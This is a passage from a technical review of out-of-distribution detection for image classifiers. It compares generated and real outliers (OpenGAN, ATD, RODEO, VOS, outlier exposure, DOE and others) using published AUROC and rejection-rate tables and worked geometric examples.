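To measure how well OpenGAN generalises, Kong and Ramanan used a classifier for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet and four collections of outliers: CIFAR-10 pictures, house numbers, handwritten digits and street scenes. They used one collection for training or for choosing the discriminator and tested on all four. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 tests in which the test outliers came from a different collection, calculated from their published results:

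| Training outliers | Discriminator on pixels | Discriminator on features |
|---|---|---|
| Real outliers only | 51% | 89% |
| Generated only (OpenGAN-0) | 94% | 98% |
| Real and generated | 96% | 98% |

These results isolate the generator's effect better than those for SEE-OoD, because the first and last rows differ only in whether training includes generated samples. When the discriminator was trained on pixels with only real outliers, it did no better than chance on new kinds of outlier. Adding the generator raised its AUROC by 45 percentage points. The gain was 9 points when the discriminator was trained on features, since it already generalised fairly well without a generator.

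When Kong and Ramanan used real outliers to choose the discriminator, also training it on them made no difference on features. They did not need to choose among the discriminators trained on real outliers, and took the version from the last epoch. This fits the calculation above, in which real outliers keep the ranking useful even if the generator copies the data.

Most of these outliers are easy to recognise, however, because digits and house numbers look nothing like photographs of objects. Kong and Ramanan also enlarged the smaller images to 64 by 64 pixels, which blurs them, so a discriminator could partly rely on blur.

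In a harder test, the outliers were held-out classes of the same dataset. For TinyImageNet, 20 classes were familiar and the other 180 were outliers. For each of the other datasets, six classes were familiar and four were outliers. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five random splits:

| Dataset | Largest probability | OpenGAN-0 on pixels | OpenGAN-0 on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
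| SVHN | 88.6% | 88.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 79.5% | 90.7% |

Using features helped a lot on SVHN and TinyImageNet but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. The figures probably overstate performance, because Kong and Ramanan appear to have used the same validation images to choose the discriminators and to measure how well they performed.

They also compared the discriminator's output with reconstruction error, using a BiGAN, which can provide both because it includes a network that turns images back into noise. On SVHN, scoring with the discriminator instead of reconstruction error raised the AUROC from 82.2% to 88.0% on pixels and from 97.6% to 99.3% on features.

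OpenGAN-0 did much worse on street scenes. In this test, a segmentation network had 19 known classes, and pixels showing anything else, such as strollers, were the outliers. OpenGAN-0 on features had an AUROC of 70.9%, slightly below the 72.1% obtained by using the largest softmax probability as the score. A discriminator trained only on real outliers reached 86.1%, and adding the generator raised this to 88.5%. The training outliers were of the same general kinds as the test outliers, which favours training on real examples. The outliers also appeared in the same scenes as the familiar objects, so they were probably closer to the familiar data than digits are to photographs.

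Kong and Ramanan acknowledge the risk of a biased validation set. They also found that the discriminator's output is poorly calibrated, so a threshold of 0.5 would not work, but a threshold chosen using held-out familiar images would work.

Another concern is that OpenGAN scores test images with the network in training mode, as Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* Some of the network's layers then rescale each input using averages over the whole batch, so an image's score depends on the other images tested with it. A system that receives images one at a time could not score them this way.

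### Images altered on purpose

A detector that works well on ordinary outliers may still fail on images altered to mislead it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues searched for such alterations with projected gradient descent, which changes an image in small steps that each move the detector's score in the wrong direction. The attack keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, here 8/255 of the brightness range, which they found too small to alter what an image shows.

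The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, averaged over eight sets of outliers. ALOE is an earlier defence that trains a classifier with the confidence loss on altered images, including altered real outliers. The Mahalanobis distance is how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much familiar features vary in each direction. ATD ("adversarially trained discriminator") is the method Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose.

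| Detector | No images altered | Familiar images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN on pixels | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE with largest probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

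These figures limit the possible rejection rates. At 95% acceptance, the rejection rate cannot exceed the AUROC divided by 0.95. The vision transformer, with an AUROC of 99.5%, rejected at least 90% of unaltered outliers but at most 52% of altered ones. OpenGAN on pixels rejected fewer than 1% of altered outliers, so training against a generator did not protect OpenGAN from this kind of attack.

ATD keeps the feature generator and adds altered images to the discriminator's training. Its features come from a network $f$ that other researchers' methods had already made resistant to small changes. With $x^*$ for any permitted alteration of $x$, the objective is

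$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\Big[\log \min_{x^*} D(f(x^*))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\Big[\log\Big(1-\max_{x^*} D(f(x^*))\Big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator thus trains on the version of each familiar image that it scores as least familiar, and on the version of each real outlier that it scores as most familiar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that generated features don't need to be altered, because the generator already produces them to fool the discriminator. Altering them as well lowered the AUROC slightly.

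The researchers used pictures of food as the real outliers and pictures of house numbers to choose the discriminator. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They attacked ATD with 100 steps per image and the other detectors with 10, so a weaker attack does not explain ATD's lead.

ATD depends heavily on its features. When both familiar images and outliers were altered, replacing those features with ones from an ordinary classifier lowered the AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%. Training the discriminator on unaltered images instead gave 51.1%, and having the networks work on images rather than features gave 56.0%. The last change also removes the resistant network $f$, so it doesn't show that generating features is better in itself. None of these versions removes the generator, so its contribution is unclear.

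Resistance to alterations can conflict with a tight acceptance region. In an example with points in a plane, altering the familiar points during training pushed the boundary outwards, because the region then had to include their altered versions. Altering the real outliers pulled the boundary inwards, but only on the side with outliers.

### Varied outliers close to the data

ATD still needs suitable real outliers, as its generator evidently does not make up for poor ones. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) trained ATD and ALOE with house numbers, digits or noise as outliers instead of photographs of objects. Both became notably worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially when an attacker altered the images.

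Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that training outliers should be varied, close to the familiar data and clearly different in meaning. They support the first two requirements with theorems about bell curves. The theorem on closeness depends on how the detector sets its threshold. For example, in one dimension, suppose familiar inputs and test outliers follow bell curves centred on 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers are also centred on 3, the ideal boundary is halfway, at 1.5, and the detector accepts 6.7% of test outliers. If the training outliers are centred on 6, the boundary moves to 3 and the detector accepts half of the test outliers.

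A user who sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs gets a boundary of 1.64 in both cases and rejects 91% of test outliers. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect closer outliers to produce a tighter region. The evidence that closer outliers help comes from experiments with real networks, which may learn less from outliers that are easy to recognise.

The argument for variety does not depend on the threshold. It extends the earlier example, which had outliers on one or both sides of the data, to many dimensions. If the outliers surround the data at a fixed distance, the ideal boundary is a closed sphere.

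RODEO creates its outliers with a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The method finds words close in meaning to the name of a known class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". The diffusion model then starts from a familiar image with added noise. At each step, CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, steers the image towards one of these words or descriptions. After a filter removes results that still look familiar, a classifier trains on altered versions of the familiar and generated images.

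On altered images, RODEO's AUROC exceeded that of earlier methods by up to 50%, and on unaltered images it was competitive. CLIP provides all the guidance for creating the outliers, and the images are complete before the classifier trains on them, so the classifier's mistakes don't affect them.

### Sampling from the tails of a distribution

If the features of each class follow a simple distribution, a formula can replace the generator. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, assume that they follow multivariate normal distributions. These have a separate mean $\mu_k$ for each class but share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary together. VOS stands for "virtual outlier synthesis". Each training step works as follows:

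1. The network computes the features of a batch of labelled images. Each class has a queue of recent features, and the new features replace the same number of stored ones.
2. The method estimates $\mu_k$ as the average of the features in the queue for class $k$. It estimates $\Sigma$ from the differences between stored features and their class means.
3. It draws samples $v$ from each class's distribution and keeps those with a density below a small threshold $\epsilon$. These are the outliers.
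4. The classifier's last layer turns each outlier into logits, and the method computes its energy, $E(v) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(v)}$. It does the same for the familiar images.
5. A small network $\phi$ turns the energy into a single number. Gradient descent then lowers the ordinary training loss plus $\beta$ times the following:

$$L_{\text{unc}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[-\log\sigma(\phi(E(v)))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log\left(1-\sigma(\phi(E(x)))\right)\right]$$

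Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for telling outliers from familiar images. At test time the score is $1-\sigma(\phi(E(x)))$, the estimated probability that the image $x$ is familiar.

With many features, even the least likely samples are only slightly further from the mean than typical ones. Suppose a class has 512 features and the method keeps only the least likely of 10,000 samples. In one dimension, that sample would be about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, whereas half of all samples are within 0.7. In 512 dimensions, typical samples have a Mahalanobis distance of about 22.6 from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 is at about 25.3, only 12% further out than a typical familiar image. This places the outlier near the boundary, as intended, but only if the normal distribution fits well. If real features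 spread more widely than the estimate, the "outlier" may lie among them. The method also checks the density only under the class that the sample came from, so in principle the sample could belong to another class.

Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, in which a network finds the objects in an image and labels each one. The familiar objects came from PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, or from the driving dataset Berkeley DeepDrive. The GAN in the comparison is that of Lee and colleagues. The table gives the outlier rejection rate at 95% acceptance:

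| Familiar objects | Test outliers | Largest probability | Energy, no outliers in training | GAN | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO | 29.0% | 43.1% | 39.1% | 52.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 26.9% | 41.3% | 40.0% | 48.7% |
| DeepDrive | MS-COCO | 19.1% | 39.9% | 43.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepDrive | OpenImages | 21.0% | 45.0% | 49.4% | 64.5% |

VOS rejected between 9 and 15 percentage points more outliers than the GAN method in every test. Neither method much changed the network's ability to find and label familiar objects. On PASCAL VOC, the GAN method did worse than the energy score of a network trained without any outliers. The methods may also differ in their losses and scores, so the table doesn't show that sampling from a formula is itself better than using a generator.

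The classifier influences where VOS places its outliers only by changing the features. As training moves the features of a class, the estimated distribution and its tail move too. If the classifier keeps accepting outliers in one part of the tail, VOS does not respond by sampling more there, whereas a generator like ConfGAN's would shift its samples towards that area.

### Nearest neighbours and diffusion models

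Later methods relax the assumption of normally distributed classes. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, describe one called non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS). It measures how far the features of each familiar image are from their nearest neighbours and treats the most isolated ones as the boundary of the data, which can therefore have any shape. It then draws samples from normal distributions based on these boundary features and keeps the least likely. According to Jung and colleagues, NPOS needs more computation and depends more on good features, such as those of CLIP. As with VOS, the outliers change when the features change, but not in response to the classifier's mistakes.

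VOS and NPOS produce only features, so a person cannot check the outliers by eye. Dream-OOD, the method proposed in *Dream the Impossible*, generates pictures instead. It learns a feature space that connects images with their class names, samples from unlikely parts of this space, and passes the samples to Stable Diffusion, a large image generator. Mirzaei and colleagues object that starting from features instead of a real image biases the pictures towards what Stable Diffusion already tends to produce. RODEO starts from familiar images for this reason. Dream-OOD does not adjust its samples to the mistakes of the classifier that will train on them.

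*BOOD* uses a classifier's decisions more directly. It selects familiar features close to a boundary between two known classes, shifts them until they cross it, and generates images from them with a diffusion model. The shift has to stop soon after the crossing, because features shifted slightly further could belong to an ordinary member of the neighbouring class. The boundaries between known classes therefore determine where the outliers go, but they don't show which unfamiliar images a detector wrongly accepts. An adversarial generator can learn this from its opponent.

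### Rules from 2025 and 2026

Methods from 2025 and 2026 differ in how far from the data they place outliers. Jung and colleagues argue that samples near the boundary are too similar to familiar images, so they designed ARES to place outliers as far away as possible. ARES first blends each training image with pictures of fractals, then mixes the features of random pairs of blended images. Finally, it fits a single normal distribution to all the mixed features and samples from its tail, much as VOS does for each class.

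The mixing step, which Jung and colleagues call "expansion", usually moves features towards the centre. Averaging two random points in equal parts halves the average squared distance from the centre. Mixing therefore fills the gaps between classes, and any greater distance from the data must come from the fractals and the tail. ARES uses the classifier's current features but not its errors.

In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) aim to generate outliers that are neither too close to the data nor too easy to recognise. For each class, they find the directions in feature space along which familiar images vary least. They create an outlier by starting at the class mean and moving along one of these directions. They choose the length of the step so that the outlier's squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles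 of the distances for held-out familiar images.

For example, suppose that these percentiles are 100 and 144 and that the variance along the chosen direction is 0.04. A step of length $a$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $a^2/0.04$, so its length must be between 2.0 and 2.4. By this measure, the outlier is no more unusual than some familiar images, but it deviates from the mean only in a direction in which familiar images hardly vary.

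Karzanov and Detyniecki report better results than earlier methods on outliers from the same domain as the familiar data, such as unseen animal breeds. The directions and step lengths change as the features change during training. The classifier's scores for the outliers affect only its own loss, so they do not change where the next outliers go.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, criticise methods of this kind for relying on fixed rules, and use a learned explorer instead. They work with graphs, such as molecules, rather than images. An encoder turns each graph into a point, and training gathers the points into clusters. The explorer is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It starts midway between two cluster centres and moves through the space in steps. A decoder turns the points it visits into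 artificial graphs, and a detector trains on these and the real ones.

The reward penalises the agent for coming too close to a cluster. The penalty is 1 at the cluster's edge, 0.25 halfway through a safety margin around it, and 0 beyond the margin. Another rule stops the agent from moving further from the overall centre than the most distant training graph. The training also encourages varied movement, especially near the edges of clusters, which acts as a spread term.

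Sun and colleagues compared 16 methods on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar graph datasets, and the method had the best average rank. In a test on four of the pairs, removing the learned explorer lowered the AUROC by an average of 11%. Learning where to sample therefore seems to help, at least for graphs.

The method learns its policy, but the detector has no influence on where the outliers fall. The reward depends only on distances to the clusters, and the detector starts training after the explorer has finished. The explorer therefore learns to reach a region that its designers specified in advance. An adversarial version would have to reward the explorer for finding graphs that the detector wrongly accepts, and keep training it as the detector improves.

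## When the learned region is tighter than a fixed one

Whether a trained generator gives a tighter acceptance region depends on what it replaces. One alternative is to apply a fixed score to an ordinarily trained classifier, but ordinary training teaches the classifier little about where its data end. Another is to train the classifier against noise from a fixed distribution, but such noise rarely falls near the data. A third is to train it against a fixed set of real outliers, which may cover only one side of the data.

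### The tightest region for two round clouds

Suppose inputs are points in a plane and there are two familiar classes, each following a round normal distribution with standard deviation 1. One class is centred at $(-10, 0)$ and the other at $(10, 0)$. A point lies within a distance $r$ of its class centre with probability $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$, which reaches 0.95 at $r = 2.45$. The smallest region that accepts 95% of each class is therefore two discs of radius 2.45. Each has an area of 18.8, and together they cover about 37.6.

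A classifier can separate the two classes perfectly without learning anything about these discs. With $\mu_k$ for the centre of class $k$, the log density of the class is

$$\log p(x \mid k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 + \mu_k \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The term $-\frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$ makes the density decrease far from the data. It is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the softmax formula. The remaining terms are linear in $x$, so a linear classifier can predict the class as well as any other.

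The linear classifier's confidence depends only on the horizontal coordinate and rises in both directions from the midline. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar points accepts every point whose horizontal coordinate is above 8.36 or below −8.36. These two half-planes have infinite area. They cover 83% of a square that runs from −50 to 50 in each direction, while the two discs cover less than 0.4% of it.

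The fixed score still works for some outliers. It rejects practically all of a third cloud centred at $(0, 0)$, between the two classes, as the discs do. But it accepts practically all of a cloud centred at $(20, 0)$, which the discs reject.

### The energy score

The energy score, $\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, is another fixed score. It is the negative of the energy described earlier, so a high value marks an image as familiar. Unlike the largest probability, it changes if every logit rises by the same amount. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives one image a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the others, and gives a second image a logit of 12 for one class and 7 for the others. Both images have a largest probability of 94%, but their energy scores are 5.1 and 12.1.

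The energy score can therefore separate images that have the same largest probability, provided that familiar images tend to have larger logits. Cross-entropy does not ensure this, because it depends only on the probabilities. In the example with two clouds, the ideal linear classifier's energy score also rises with distance from the midline, so it accepts the same two half-planes.

### What unlimited uniform noise can do

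In theory, training against uniform noise solves the half-plane problem. If the noise is uniform over a large box, the ideal classifier accepts the set $A$ where $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is at least some value $t$.

The argument behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no region in the box that accepts the same share of familiar inputs as $A$ can be smaller. Let $B$ be any such region. The part of $A$ outside $B$ and the part of $B$ outside $A$ then contain equal shares of familiar inputs, say $m$. The density is at least $t$ in the first part, so its volume is at most $m/t$. The density is below $t$ in the second part, so its volume is at least $m/t$. The volume of $B$ is therefore at least that of $A$.

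With unlimited data and capacity, a generator cannot produce a region with less volume than uniform noise does, but it can match that region if its samples lead to the same ranking.

A generator could still do better against a particular kind of outlier. For example, if the only familiar class is the one centred at $(10, 0)$ and all test outliers come from a similar cloud centred at $(10, 4)$, the disc accepts about 4% of the outliers. Training on outliers from that cloud would give a horizontal boundary at a height of 1.64. The region below it accepts only about 1% of the outliers and the same 95% of familiar points. This region has infinite area, so the smallest region does not always reject the most outliers of interest.

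### Why a limited number of noise samples is not enough

A real classifier trains on a limited number of outliers, and uniform noise wastes most of them. In the earlier two-square experiment, Lee and colleagues got a much tighter confident region from 100 outliers drawn from $[-20, 20]^2$ than from 100 drawn from $[-50, 50]^2$.

For the two clouds above, the ring around one centre runs from the edge of the disc at 2.45 out to a distance of 5. If the developer scatters 100 outliers evenly over the larger square, an average of 0.6 fall in this ring, and there is a 55% chance that none do. With the smaller square, the average is 3.7 and the chance that none do is about 2%.

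Lee and colleagues expect that enough samples from the larger square would produce the same tight region. In a plane this is affordable, since 16% of points drawn from the larger square also lie in the smaller one. In $d$ dimensions, however, the share of points from $[-50, 50]^d$ that land in $[-20, 20]^d$ is $0.4^d$:

| Dimensions | Share in the smaller box | Samples needed for 100 in the smaller box |
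|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 625 |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 950,000 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | About $10^{-1222}$ | About $10^{1224}$ |

The strongest argument for a generator over fixed noise is that if the generator learns to place its samples near the data, they won't nearly all be easy to reject.

But the experiment with two squares uses no generator. Each set of outliers comes from a fixed distribution, so the result supports training on outliers near the data, but not adversarial training in particular. Lee and colleagues also knew where the data were and chose the smaller square accordingly.

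A fixed rule can place samples near the data without such knowledge. *Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders* (Möller, Botache and colleagues, 2021) starts from a randomly chosen training point and moves it in random steps until it is at least a chosen distance from every training point. A softer version sometimes stops earlier, which lets outliers enter gaps in the data. The method works on the compressed representation of an autoencoder, which then decodes the results into ordinary inputs.

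In one test, the familiar data were 2,000 noisy sine waves. Möller and colleagues had generated the waves themselves, so they could also draw outliers from the known tails of the distribution. They trained one detector on those outliers and others on outliers from their sampling rules. The detectors trained with the sampling rules had $F_1$ scores, which combine precision and recall, only 1% to 2% lower. Even with a cruder rule that placed outliers on a sphere around the data, the score was only 2% lower.

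The results show that a detector can benefit from nearby outliers without an adversary, but they come from sine waves, which are much simpler than photographs, and include no comparison with a GAN. The extra difficulty of adversarial training is justified only if the generator covers the boundary better than a non-adversarial rule for generating outliers, or finds mistakes that the rule misses.

Noise can also be too easy to recognise, however many samples there are. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as training outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Lee and colleagues likewise found that real photographs improved a house-number classifier more than synthetic noise did.

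### Fixed sets of real outliers

Real outliers help only if they constrain the classifier where test outliers fall. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Lee and colleagues trained against house numbers, for example, became worse at rejecting scenes and objects. They also ran the reverse experiment, training an SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. The table compares the rejection rates at 95% acceptance with those of joint training, which used the same type of network:

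| Known classes | Training outliers in the fixed set | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Fixed set | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

Training with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers helped the house-number classifier on every unseen set. Its rejection rate for Gaussian noise rose from 56.1% to 100.0%, although noise looks nothing like the photographs. With AlexNet, an older convolutional network, training with house numbers as outliers again lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's rejection rate for LSUN, from 10.7% to 8.1%.

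The asymmetry probably arises because CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more than house numbers, so a classifier that has to reject all the photographs can learn what house numbers have in common. Lee and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to the narrow coverage of the house-number outliers.

They also describe joint training as better than training on explicit outlier datasets. Their results support this for CIFAR-10, where the fixed set was a poor choice. For SVHN, the fixed set did slightly better, so the generator's advantage depended on the quality of the fixed set it was compared with.

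### Outlier exposure and the comparison with a GAN

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed outlier exposure to avoid depending on such a narrow set. They train an already trained classifier for ten more epochs on familiar images and a large, varied collection of outliers. For outliers, the loss is the cross-entropy from the prediction to the uniform distribution. This equals the KL term in the confidence loss plus a constant, so it trains the network in the same way.

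Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For larger images, they used pictures from about 22,000 ImageNet categories and removed those in the standard 1,000 categories. They set the weight of the outlier loss to 0.5 using separate validation outliers and kept it for every test set.

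The table gives the average AUROC with the largest probability as the score. The last two columns show the share of familiar images that the system rejects when the threshold catches 95% of outliers, so lower is better:

| Known classes | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, outlier exposure | Familiar images rejected, ordinary | Familiar images rejected, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
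| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The benefit extended to outliers unlike those in training. For example, an SVHN classifier trained with photographs as outliers also detected emojis. Outlier exposure could improve another kind of detector, one with an extra output trained to estimate confidence. With TinyImageNet as the familiar data, it raised that detector's AUROC from 63.4% to 90.6%.

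Hendrycks and colleagues then compared real outliers with images from Lee and colleagues' GAN, and concluded that synthetic outliers work less well than real and diverse ones. Under their conditions, joint training raised the AUROC by only 1.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.1 for CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure raised it by much more in the main experiment, which was separate: 8.5 and 14.8 points.

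Outlier exposure used a huge collection of real photographs, while the GAN was trained only on familiar images. The comparison therefore shows that a good collection beats this generator, but it leaves open what a developer should do without one, as might happen with medical scans or industrial sensors.

### The distance between training and test outliers

Even a large collection of training outliers may differ from the outliers a system meets in use. *W-DOE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the resulting error. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, the limit grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the training and test outliers, which here is the average distance inputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

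Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that their upper limit degrades linearly with this distance. They conclude that detection performance does too, but actual performance may be much better than the limit. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained to reject photographs also rejected all the Gaussian noise, despite how different the two are.

A one-dimensional simulation in the same paper puts the boundary halfway between familiar inputs and training outliers. As the training outliers move further away, the detector accepts about 2%, 16% and then 50% of test outliers. Like the theorem about close outliers in *RODEO*, this result doesn't hold if the user sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, because the boundary then doesn't depend on how far away the training outliers are. More distant outliers could still loosen the region if they all lie on the wrong side of the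 data, or if they are too easy for a network to learn much from.

### Searching for harder versions of real outliers

Some methods start from real outliers and search for harder versions of them. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) introduced distribution-agnostic outlier exposure (DOE). Its adversary is a small change to the classifier's own weights, so DOE needs no second network and produces no images.

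Changing the weights has the same effect as changing the input to a layer. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, $z$ its input and $I + \lambda A$ a small transformation, then

$$W(I + \lambda A)\,z = W\,[(I + \lambda A)\,z]$$

The left-hand side is a layer with altered weights and an unchanged input, and the right-hand side is the same layer with its original weights and an altered input. So training the altered network on an ordinary outlier is similar to training the original network on a transformed one. But for a whole network, Wang and colleagues' proof relies on an approximation, and the transformed input may not correspond to any real image.

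After a warm-up period of ordinary outlier exposure, each training step works as follows:

1. The method draws a batch of familiar images and a batch of real outliers.
2. It finds a direction in which changing the weights makes the outliers harder, and adds this to a running average of earlier directions.
3. It computes the cross-entropy on familiar images with the normal weights, and the outlier loss with the altered weights.
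4. A gradient step lowers the weighted sum of the two.

To measure how hard an outlier is, the method estimates the regret, which is the gap between the classifier's current loss and the best loss it could achieve. Wang and colleagues prefer regret to the loss itself because the classifier may be unable to improve on some outliers that have a high loss. Their estimate is the squared derivative of the outlier loss when all logits are scaled up or down together. For the confidence loss, this works out as

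$$\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) f_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\right)^2$$

This estimate is zero when all the logits are equal, and about 17.8 when one of ten logits is 5 and the rest are 0. So in practice, the search looks for changes that make the classifier confident about outliers. ConfGAN trains its generator for a similar purpose, but DOE always starts from real outliers.

W-DOE adds a penalty on how far the altered weights move an outlier's features from their original position. Wang and colleagues introduced the penalty because DOE's unrestricted search made training unstable. A wider search covers more kinds of outlier but can require the network to learn more than it can, so an intermediate range works best.

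They compared the methods over five runs with TinyImageNet as the training outliers. The score was the largest logit in every case. The table gives average rejection rates at 95% acceptance:

| Known classes | Outlier exposure | DOE | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

The search improved W-DOE by 11.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.3 on CIFAR-10. The paper reports larger gains of 20.3 and 8.3 points as its main result. A likely reason for the difference is that the main comparison did not use the same score for both methods.

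The search is less useful when familiar images are mixed into the training outliers by mistake. In a test on the harder of two datasets, when familiar images made up 10% of the supposed outliers, W-DOE rejected 69.2% of test outliers and outlier exposure rejected 59.5%. When the share rose to 50%, W-DOE rejected only 39.1%, compared with 43.5% for outlier exposure. Making mislabelled familiar images harder probably trains the classifier to reject more images that it should accept.

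### How good plain classifiers have become

Comparisons with a weak classifier can make any form of outlier training look useful. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) found that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. They trained a plain classifier with stronger data augmentation and a better learning-rate schedule, among other improvements, and used its largest logit as the score. This matched or beat more complicated methods on standard tests.

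Their finding casts doubt on how far the early results for joint training apply to current systems. Lee and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 80% accurate and rejected only about 14% of the real outliers in each test set. In *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary classifier with 95% accuracy rejected an average of 68% of outliers that differ clearly from CIFAR-10, more than the 25% to 39% that joint training achieved. The test sets differ, so the comparison is only rough.

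Wan and colleagues followed the protocol of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detectors. OpenOOD separates near outliers, which resemble the familiar data but show other classes, from far outliers, which also look different. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, near outliers come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and far outliers include digits, house numbers and textures. The benchmark also includes a test with larger images from ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

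All the classifiers were ResNet-18s. Two of the methods in the table below use ordinary training with a fixed score. LogitNorm also needs no outliers, but it keeps the overall size of the logits constant during training, which limits overconfidence. The remaining methods train on real outliers. AOE, proposed by Wan and colleagues, replaces the uniform target for each outlier with a flattened version of the classifier's own prediction, so the prediction for an outlier such as a school bus can stay closer to "truck" than to "cat".

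The table gives rejection rates at 95% acceptance from the paper, which a journal accepted in July 2026:

| Known classes | Test outliers | Largest probability | Energy | LogitNorm | Outlier exposure | DOE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 51.8% | 38.7% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 79.6% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 68.3% | 58.3% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 84.4% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 45.2% | 44.4% | 37.1% | 69.3% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
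| CIFAR-100 | Far | 41.3% | 43.4% | 46.4% | 45.2% | 54.6% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 45.2% | 39.8% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 64.6% | 65.1% | 74.7% | 64.8% | 62.4% | 66.9% |

Outlier exposure helped most on near outliers for the two CIFAR datasets, where it rejected 24 to 28 percentage points more of them than using an ordinary classifier's largest probability did. Part of this gain may come from the choice of training outliers, which are Tiny ImageNet pictures. One of the two near test sets also comes from Tiny ImageNet, and although the categories do not overlap, the images probably share a visual style.

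On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure gained only 2.3 points for near outliers and 0.2 for far ones. Its AUROC for far outliers was 88.2%, lower than the 90.1% from ordinary training. LogitNorm rejected more far outliers than any of the methods that trained on them, so a fixed score with better training can produce the tighter region.

The energy score did slightly better than the largest probability on far outliers for two datasets, but much worse on both kinds of outlier for CIFAR-10. Earlier comparisons in object detection favoured the energy score, so the choice depends on the task.

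DOE's results were also less favourable than in Wang and colleagues' tests. It rejected more outliers than ordinary outlier exposure in only one of the six rows. On ImageNet-200, accuracy on the known classes was 79.9% with DOE, 86.4% with ordinary training and 85.8% with outlier exposure. Searching for harder outliers therefore does not reliably improve on a fixed set.

### Comparisons that leave out adversarial generators

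Wan and colleagues' comparison includes no method that trains a generator against the classifier. Its methods for training with outliers all start from a collection of real images, although some mix or transform them. The results therefore can't show how joint training, ConfGAN or SEE-OoD would perform under the same protocol. Wang and colleagues' main experiments also omit these generators.

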